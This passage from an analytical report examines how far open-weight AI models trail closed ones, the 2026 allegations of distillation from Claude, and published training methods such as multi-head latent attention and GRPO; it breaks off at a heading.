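| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability (ECI), 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
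| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Progress Index) | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |

Epoch AI's two general estimates of the lag, three months and then four, are weak evidence that it is slowly growing. The earlier estimate averages over levels of capability, counting each level once, on the day an open-weight model reached it. The later one averages over days, so it also includes the waiting time after each release. The earlier estimate covers nearly three years, while the later one covers only five months. Four months is also well inside the earlier estimate's margin of error.

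The lag is longer for people who run models at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro shortened the lag for companies that can rent a large cluster of processors, but it didn't directly help people running models on a laptop.

### Why the estimates differ

#### What counts as catching up

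Benchmark scores are noisy, so researchers must decide how close two models' scores have to be to count as a match. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the scores for each. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model can pass this test even if it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

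The uncertainty in the scores is large compared with the gap between open-weight and closed models. Kimi K2.6, one of the leading open-weight models in spring 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, a closed model, scored 158.2, which falls inside that interval. Epoch AI's method partly corrects for errors that affect both models in the same way, but a lag of "four months" is still less precise than it sounds.

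Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models depend on the index used and on how small score differences are treated. Epoch AI rated the model on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, because the difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. By that count, the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka, who used a different index and compared the scores directly, put the model 71 days behind on the day it came out.

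#### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so they may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. A developer can also train heavily on similar tasks without using the questions themselves. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively for public ones. If so, its four-month estimate of the lag is too low.

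A comparison across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 suggests that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a set score on a benchmark, such as 40% or 45%, to when an open-weight model passed the same score.

Part of that difference may come from how people run the tests. Testers with private questions often avoid sending them to the Chinese company that made the model, and instead use an outside host that promises not to keep them. Some hosts run the model with small faults that lower its score, which would make open-weight models look worse on private tests in particular. Training on the test is still more likely to be the main cause.

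A counterexample came in July 2026, when Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3 on AA-Briefcase, a new and fully private test in which models work through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Kimi K3 scored 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574 but ahead of every other model, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Fable 5 had been out for less than seven weeks when Kimi K3's weights appeared, so the lag on this test was about half of the 95 days that Raschka found overall. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. This result makes it doubtful that the newest open-weight models are good only at tests their developers have seen, though a single result can't overturn a pattern across many benchmarks.

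#### Which skills

AISI tested hacking in two ways and found different lags. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also measured how far the models could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a weaker closed model of about the same age.

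AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence. It also could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. Losing track of long plans would matter beyond hacking, because many of the tasks people now want AI to do are long.

CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

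The short lag on general indexes is an average across skills, including some where open-weight models are close to closed ones and others where they are far behind. An index made mostly of short public tests tends to give a shorter lag than one made of long private tasks, even if both are computed correctly.

#### A new set of tests

The gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index has changed a lot in 2026. At the end of April, the best open-weight models trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points, 54 to 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In the October scores that Willison listed, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

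Artificial Analysis had replaced the index in the meantime. It used version 4.3.2, which had ten tests, for the October score, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine. The new version drops three of the old tests, adds tests of programming and scientific work, and uses harder or refined versions of several others. Closed labs had also released stronger models by December, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

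Without scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals on both versions, it is hard to say how much each change contributed. If the old tests had become too easy for the best models, they would have hidden real differences that the new tests reveal. Moonshot AI may also have tuned its model for the old tests. A gap of 11 or 12 points doesn't contradict Raschka's 93 days, though, because closed labs may have improved a lot in three months.

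#### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag as defined above measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now matched. But people usually want to know when they will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one, which nobody can measure until it happens.

An average of past lags can be misleading because it counts only the capability levels that open-weight models have already matched, which are the quick ones. Suppose open-weight models matched nine levels after three months each, but a tenth is still unmatched after a year. The average lag is three months, and it will stay there as long as the tenth remains unmatched. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers only levels that had already been matched, so it has this weakness as a forecast.

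AISI wants to know how soon open-weight models will match current closed ones, because the lag is the time defenders have to prepare before new hacking abilities become available without safeguards. It found that the lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and had narrowed to 4 to 7 months in 2026. But it warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

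Extrapolating a trend in the lag is even riskier, because the measurements conflict even on its direction. AISI found that the lag in hacking was narrowing, while in the comparison of 17 benchmarks the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Any such trend depends on a handful of open-weight releases, so a single strong or disappointing model can change it.

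#### Models that nobody outside can use

All these estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed models released to the public. Epoch AI and Raschka both note that closed labs may have stronger unreleased models. Suppose a lab finishes a model in June and releases it in August, and an open-weight model matches it in November. The measured lag is three months, but the lab had the capability five months before an open-weight model did.

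Open-weight and closed labs both finish their models some time before they release them. If closed labs wait longer, published lags understate how far ahead they are. They probably do wait longer, at least for models they consider dangerous, such as Mythos Preview.

### What a steady lag leaves open

The diffusion view is right that closed models usually reach new levels of capability first. No open-weight model clearly leads the public frontier in any of these general estimates, though Llama 3.1 405B came closest with a statistical tie. Open-weight releases themselves therefore rarely raise the public frontier.

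A lag is the difference between two dates, so it stays the same when both dates shift equally. It therefore can't show whether the closed labs would have moved just as fast without open releases. Suppose Birch, one of the two invented labs from the start, publishes its weights. Alder's engineers borrow its design and reach the next level in August, and Birch reaches it in December. If Birch keeps its weights private, Alder gets there in October and Birch the following February. The lag is four months either way, but the frontier moves two months sooner when Birch publishes.

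The diffusion view's claim that closed labs learn little from weaker models also needs evidence beyond a lag in overall capability. Kimi K3 was about three months behind overall but beat one of OpenAI's best models at producing office documents. Open-weight models may also be ahead in efficiency. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time, and at the developers' advertised prices each task cost $0.28 with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 with Anthropic's. Some of that difference may be Anthropic's profit margin rather than a higher cost of running its model. Still, a lab that is months ahead in capability could well be behind in doing the same work cheaply.

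#### What each view expects of the lag

The diffusion view makes the firmest prediction, which is that open-weight models should trail closed ones for as long as closed labs keep their advantage in resources. The lag can be of any length and can change over time, for example between three and eight months. The view would be wrong if open-weight models regularly reached new levels of capability first.

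If open releases speed up the frontier, the lag could stay the same, shrink or grow. It stays the same if they help every developer equally, shrinks if they mainly help followers, and grows if they mainly frighten the leaders into hurrying. A short lag is therefore not proof of acceleration, though people who hold the acceleration view sometimes treat it as proof. Their view does require followers close enough to worry the leaders, and a lag of three to seven months is short enough for that. In Bostrom's argument, a leader three months ahead could not spend six more months on safety without risking its lead.

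If the dampening view is right, the lag should shrink, at least for a while, because the leaders would slow down and the followers would catch up. But the lag would also shrink if the leaders kept their pace and the followers sped up. Telling these apart requires looking at the leaders' pace as well as the lag.

In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 147.3 for o3 in April 2025 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August, or about 0.7 points a month. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159.4, a rise of about 1.1 points a month since GPT-5. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all published strong open-weight models during that time. These rough figures cover only one company, but they are evidence against the idea that open-weight models had already slowed the frontier drastically. OpenAI might still have progressed faster without those models.

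#### Evidence that would separate the views

If open-weight releases speed up the frontier, closed labs might release better models ahead of schedule after a strong open-weight release more than after a strong closed one. If they hurried as much after a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 as after an open-weight one such as Kimi K3, competition would explain it and openness would add little. This is hard to test because only a few open-weight releases have been strong enough to matter, and closed labs release models so often that a new one will follow any event within weeks.

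A developer that stopped publishing weights but kept selling models of the same quality would provide a cleaner comparison, because only openness would change. If the closed labs then slowed down, that would support the acceleration view, while a speedup would support the dampening view. One company's decision might not show either effect, because others would go on publishing.

The lag behind models that closed labs withhold from general sale could also show how much open-weight developers rely on distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so few outsiders could collect its outputs. If open-weight models match it about as quickly as they have matched models on general sale, their developers can evidently make progress without copying the leader's latest model. If they take much longer, distillation is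 probably a large part of why the usual lag is only a few months.

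## Distillation: who learns from whom

Distillation could explain why open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers skips some of the work of finding out how to produce them. But developers also distill from open-weight models, and some of those developers are American companies trying to reach the frontier.

### How one model learns from another

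Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at programming. The developer collects many programming tasks and has a stronger model, the teacher, answer each one. It usually discards answers that fail some check, such as programs that don't run. It then trains the student on the remaining answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more probable. After enough answers, the student responds to similar tasks much as the teacher would.

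The procedure works by lowering a number called the loss, which is high when the student predicts badly. Write cₜ for the prompt plus the answer up to point t, yₜ for the token the teacher wrote next, and q(v | cₜ) for the probability that the student gives to token v at that point. The loss for training on text alone is

L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

This depends only on the tokens that the teacher actually wrote. But the teacher also computed a probability p(v | cₜ) for every other token in its vocabulary. A developer that has all those probabilities can train the student to match them:

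L_match = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log q(v | cₜ)

For example, suppose the teacher has written "Take the tablets with" and only three words could follow. It gives "food" a probability of 0.60, "water" 0.35 and "milk" 0.05, and happens to write "food". The student gives the same words 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The text loss is −log 0.50, or about 0.69, and training on it only pushes the student to make "food" more probable. The matching loss is about 1.27, and its minimum is 0.82, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training on this loss therefore also pushes the student to make "water" more probable and "milk" much less so.

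If the teacher continued the same sentence thousands of times, it would write "water" about 35% of the time, and a student trained only on that text would slowly approach the same probabilities. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities directly takes far fewer answers.

The term "distillation" refers to two procedures. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used it in 2015 for training one model to match another's output probabilities. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* points out that people who say Chinese models distil from GPT or Claude mean training on text those models generated.

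Anyone who runs an open-weight model can save the probabilities it computes for each token. A student model can use them directly only if it divides text into the same tokens as the teacher. A paid service usually returns only the finished text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert concludes that closed models don't expose what a student needs to match their full probabilities.

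Closed services also usually hide the long chain of reasoning that many models now write out before they answer, and this may matter more. Open-weight models show this reasoning. Google's Gemini used to show it too, and Lambert thinks Google probably hid it for fear of distillation. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

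Public weights also allow a newer method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's answers. Developers can use this method with their own models or anyone's open-weight models, but hardly with a service that returns only text. Lambert expects versions with several teachers to become more important.

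### Where copied answers enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then gives it good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Lambert thinks distillation matters most in fine-tuning, where it gives the student model its first habits of reasoning.

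Distillation helps less in reinforcement learning, because the attempts have to come from the model that is learning. Producing them takes most of the computing at that stage, so a developer short of chips can't avoid that work by copying another model. A teacher model can still grade the attempts, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert doubts that this helped DeepSeek much, because the number of samples was very small.

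Fine-tuning accounts for less of a model's final performance than it used to, and Lambert expects distillation to keep losing importance as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation still helps a lot when a developer enters a field where its model is weak. His example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A first batch of a frontier model's answers would give the student model a starting point, but the developer would then have to generate and filter more data and run a lot of reinforcement learning before its model came close to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

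Choosing a teacher is also harder than picking the best model available. Researchers have often found that a strong teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. The two leading groups that publish their fine-tuning data for reasoning models, OpenThoughts and Ai2's Olmo team, have had trouble switching to the strongest teachers. A smaller teacher often works best. So followers may get less from the newest frontier model than its developer fears.

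#### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

The matching loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that only imitates can at best match the teacher on prompts like those it trained on. This fits Amodei's view that distillation can't get Chinese developers to the American frontier.

But developers rarely stop at imitation. They can keep only the teacher's best answers, combine several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning. In Interconnects, Lambert gives Claude Sonnet as an example of a student model surpassing its teacher. Sonnet was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Opus model, and he attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from Opus. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the American frontier, but he doesn't think distillation makes it impossible.

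A developer that copied another model may still build one that leads. How good the student model can get depends on what its developer adds after distillation, and that takes resources that closed labs have more of.

### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated 10 June, the company told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne carried its report as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September, the reported figure for Alibaba was over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic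 disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged by Anthropic | Date of allegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | June 2026 |
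| Alibaba | More than 151 million (May to July) | September 2026 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the counts would probably count some exchanges twice. All of these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In October 2026, SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, called the earlier counts allegations that nobody had independently verified, in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

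Anthropic says that the February campaigns targeted the skills that most set Claude apart, namely programming, tool use, and long agentic tasks. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, at least one developer thought learning from the newest model was worthwhile, despite the difficulties Lambert describes.

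Other American companies have made similar accusations. In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of stealing American capabilities through distillation, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Just Security reports that Google has documented attempts to distill Gemini.

#### The replies

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. The Chinese embassy called a broader White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the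 campaigns happened or helped.

A lawsuit might have produced better evidence. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance said American companies preferred lobbying to suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

#### The dispute over Kimi K3

In September three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of malicious distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies may have had non-public intelligence. But Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and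 Anthropic had pushed hard for the investigation, so the advisory is not fully independent support for the two labs' claims.

One of its claims conflicts with Lambert's account. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because there was too little time. Fable 5 had been out for less than six weeks when Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3 on 16 July. Anthropic had also disabled Fable 5 worldwide for part of that time, after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June.

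The timing makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Pre-training a model of 2.8 trillion parameters would have ended long before July, but a developer can add fine-tuning data quite late. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI used the copied data in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also counts one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Both sides could be partly right if Moonshot AI collected Fable 5's answers but gained little from them before the launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out three months later, could have benefited more.

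### How much of the lag copying explains

Some of the closest observers of Chinese AI think that Washington exaggerates how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants to punish the companies that committed fraud to get access. Yet he argues that distillation explains less of Chinese performance than officials believe, and that stopping it would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. Lambert wrote in February that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve after pre-training.

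On the other side, Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security likewise says that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. These statements are consistent with almost any share of the progress between a tenth and a half coming from American models, and nobody on either side has published an estimate of the effect on China's lag in months.

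#### Counting tokens

Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot AI and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of it by MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, Ai2 fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times that would be quite reasonable. That much good data could noticeably improve a model.

He called DeepSeek's share negligible. On the same assumption, its 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. The open dataset OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion, according to the RLHF Book. DeepSeek also seems to have used some of its exchanges for grading and for politically sensitive questions.

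But Lambert's estimate predates the accusations against Alibaba. At his rate of tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 4 trillion tokens, around ten times what he estimated for the other two companies together. Many of the exchanges may have been much shorter, and Alibaba may have discarded most of the text. Still, if the count is even roughly right, the amounts no longer look small.

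The number of exchanges with Claude is a poor guide to how much a lab benefited, though. Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot AI, but Moonshot AI later published the strongest open-weight models of 2026. DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges, has also stayed among the leading open-weight developers. This suggests that copying Claude did not decide which labs came close to the frontier. The comparison is rough because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detected on its own models, and DeepSeek might have copied GPT instead.

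#### The changing gap

SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that convergence "does not establish causation", since the scores don't show how much Chinese engineers worked out for themselves and how much their models copied.

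The later widening of the gap is evidence against the strongest claims for distillation. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so by their account American models pulled ahead while the copying was already under way. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing even more. But if it were the main factor in how close Chinese models come, we would expect the gap to have stayed small.

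R1 itself is a disputed case. Fedasiuk attributes its efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek did reinforcement learning. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 on copied data, and that its claim to have needed very little computing was therefore false. Both could be true, because R1 might have started from copied answers and then gained most of its remaining ability from the new training method. In that case, R1's full cost would include part of the cost of the model that produced those answers.

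#### Why developers copy

Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that these labs distill to get around a shortage of data. American labs can buy expert-written training data from specialised companies, he writes, but China has no comparable industry. He says independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI therefore distill, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. He expects that losing the ability to distill would set the independent labs back only temporarily, since a data industry is not very hard to build.

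Later allegations weaken part of this argument. Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any lab inside a large company, but Anthropic has since made its largest accusation against Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data. If the accusation is true, a shortage of data can't be the only motive.

Computing power may be another motive. Lambert points out that anyone who cannot buy enough chips can get more computing indirectly by paying for a closed model's answers. Generating a trillion tokens takes a lot of hardware, and with distillation the teacher's hardware generates them. That would appeal to Alibaba as much as to a start-up.

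Distillation is only one of several things that Chinese developers get from the United States, so attributing the whole American contribution to it would overstate its effect. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list it with smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models in research. They focus on distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it looks easier to fix than the others.

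Distillation probably shortens the lag, especially in skills new to the follower, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the lag is so short. Developers could settle the question by training the same model with and without the copied data, but any that have done so have good reasons not to publish the result.

### Open-weight models as teachers

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed how much training on a public model's output can improve other models. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek also reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, while the same model trained on R1's answers instead solved 73%.

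Training a small model on R1's outputs worked much better than training it with reinforcement learning, and took far less computing power. The six distilled models were still weaker than R1, which was itself behind the best closed models. But they spread an existing capability by letting people with modest hardware use a kind of reasoning that had required a large model.

Since then, American developers have used Chinese models as teachers too. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. Outsiders can check this because Nvidia is one of the few companies that publish their fine-tuning data. Ai2's Olmo models learned from both open and closed teachers.

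Thinking Machines, an American AI company, pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began its fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that the amount of data matters less than the legal position. Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' answers. If Chinese developers did copy Claude and GPT, as the US agencies allege, some American companies are now learning from those models indirectly.

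Openness makes a difference here. If Moonshot AI had kept the weights of Kimi K2.5 private and sold the model as a service, it could have written the same prohibition into its terms and cut off customers who ignored it. But Thinking Machines might then have used another open model.

#### Building on a model's weights

Companies can also skip distillation and build directly on the published weights. Hsiao (July 2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. A company that does this only needs to fine-tune the model for its own customers.

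This saves more than distillation does, but it gives the company a model that was already some months behind the frontier. To lead, the company would have to close that gap with its own training. Most companies that build products don't want to do that. They want a good, cheap model for a particular purpose, so the result is mainly wider use of existing capability.

#### Whether frontier labs learn from open models

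Nvidia, Ai2 and Thinking Machines are all behind the frontier, so none of these cases shows a leader improving because of an open-weight teacher. It would be much stronger evidence for the acceleration view if Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trained its best model on answers from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

xAI comes closer, but its teacher was a closed model. In the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled from OpenAI. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another, and then, when pressed, "Partly." So a well-funded American lab trained on a rival's answers without any help from open weights.

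The leading labs have less reason to do this. They have models stronger than anything public, including some they keep for internal use and for generating training data. When they use their own models, they aren't restricted by terms of service, and they can see all the reasoning and train a student to match the full probabilities.

An open-weight teacher could still help leading closed labs with a particular skill, such as office documents, at which Kimi K3 did so well, and the best teacher is often not the strongest model. A closed lab could train on an open-weight model's answers without outsiders finding out, because closed labs rarely publish their training data. One can say only that the benefit to a leading lab is probably small. If open-weight developers do help the leaders, they are more likely to do so through the methods they publish.

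### More contenders near the frontier

Copying from closed models supports the diffusion view, since it shortens followers' lag without moving the frontier. Open-weight models used as teachers can affect the frontier indirectly by bringing more developers near it. Suppose a start-up can afford to pre-train a large model but lacks good fine-tuning data. It could spend several months producing the data, or use an open-weight model to generate a first batch in a few weeks. Enough help of this kind might keep companies competing that would otherwise have given up, and one of them might eventually find an improvement that the leaders had missed. Nick Bostrom argues that additional rivals also make it harder for a leader to take its time over safety.

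The Inkling case supports the first half of this story better than the second. Thinking Machines saved time at the start of fine-tuning, but it still had to pay for pre-training, and an open teacher does little to reduce that cost. There is also no sign yet that Inkling put the leaders under pressure. An open teacher makes it cheaper to follow the leaders, but not much cheaper to overtake them.

Copying might even hold followers back. Xu has suggested that allowing some distillation could make sense if the US wants to stay ahead, because labs that depend on it may never learn to lead. Lambert relays the idea in Interconnects and compares it to the debate over advanced chips, where cutting China off may bring a short-term advantage but a stronger competitor later.

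If that were right, a successful crackdown on distillation would first lengthen the lag and later give the frontier another independent contributor. But these labs already do a lot of original research. DeepSeek changed how it did reinforcement learning, and Moonshot AI designed a new attention mechanism, while both were allegedly copying Claude. They could also use open-weight models as teachers. Lambert thinks these are now strong enough to remove much of the need for Claude or GPT. A crackdown would therefore probably slow the labs somewhat in the fields where closed models are furthest ahead, and have less effect elsewhere.

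## Methods published with open models, and whether closed labs use them

Open releases could speed the frontier most directly through published methods, because closed labs can read the papers. But a method speeds the frontier only if its savings are worthwhile and the closed lab did not already have something as good. Papers on three methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI give a fair idea of the savings. It is much harder to establish how much of this work was new to the closed labs.

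### Multi-head latent attention

When a language model writes an answer, each new token depends on the earlier ones. For each token, every layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares the new token's query with the earlier tokens' keys to determine which of them matter, then mixes in their values. Many separate "heads" do this in parallel. The model stores the old keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the conversation, and reading it from memory becomes the main limit on speed.

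DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024 to shrink this cache. Write h for the numbers that represent a token as it enters a layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these steps:

1. Multiply h by a matrix to get a much shorter list, c = W_down h.
2. Store c, along with a small extra key that records the token's position.
3. When a later token needs the keys and values, rebuild them for all the heads from c, as k = W_K c and v = W_V c.

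The model learns the three matrices together during training, so it learns to keep the information that attention needs. This design stores 576 numbers per token in each layer (*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and uses 2 bytes for each number, so a token takes up 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek engineers, compares this with two other open-weight models. The last column multiplies the paper's figures by 100,000.

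| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.3 KB | 7.0 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327.7 KB | 32.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516.1 KB | 51.6 GB |

The cache for one long conversation with Llama would fill almost two thirds of an 80-gigabyte processor's memory, while DeepSeek-V3's would fill less than a tenth. The models also differ in size and number of layers, so the attention design does not account for the whole difference. A smaller cache lets a company serve more customers on each processor and generate attempts for reinforcement learning more cheaply.

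The idea builds on published work by Google researchers, who proposed having several heads share the same keys and values in multi-query attention (2019) and grouped-query attention (2023). Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2.5 use the grouped version. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) concludes that both methods perform worse than full attention, while latent attention outperforms it with a far smaller cache.

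Moonshot AI adopted latent attention for its model, as *Kimi K2* (2025) documents. Kimi K3 uses a modified version in about a quarter of its attention layers, according to a summary of its technical report. Academics have also found ways to convert existing models to latent attention, and *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two such projects.

### Group relative policy optimization

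In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. Success on an easy question deserves less credit than success on a hard one, so training needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model should do on a given question. In 2017 OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network called the value model. That network is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot to the memory and computing that training needs.

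*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward is the baseline. If the answers earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can go, and uses a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself.

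Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and is right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If three answers had been right, each would have got about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

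DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on a benchmark of competition problems after training with GRPO. GRPO does not need a value model, but it requires generating several answers to every question, so it best suits developers that can generate text efficiently, for instance with latent attention.

DeepSeek later used GRPO for V3 and R1, and other developers quickly adopted the method. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a Meta project that used GRPO to train a model to repair software. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in a hand-checked benchmark, which was the best result for a medium-sized model.

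### MuonClip

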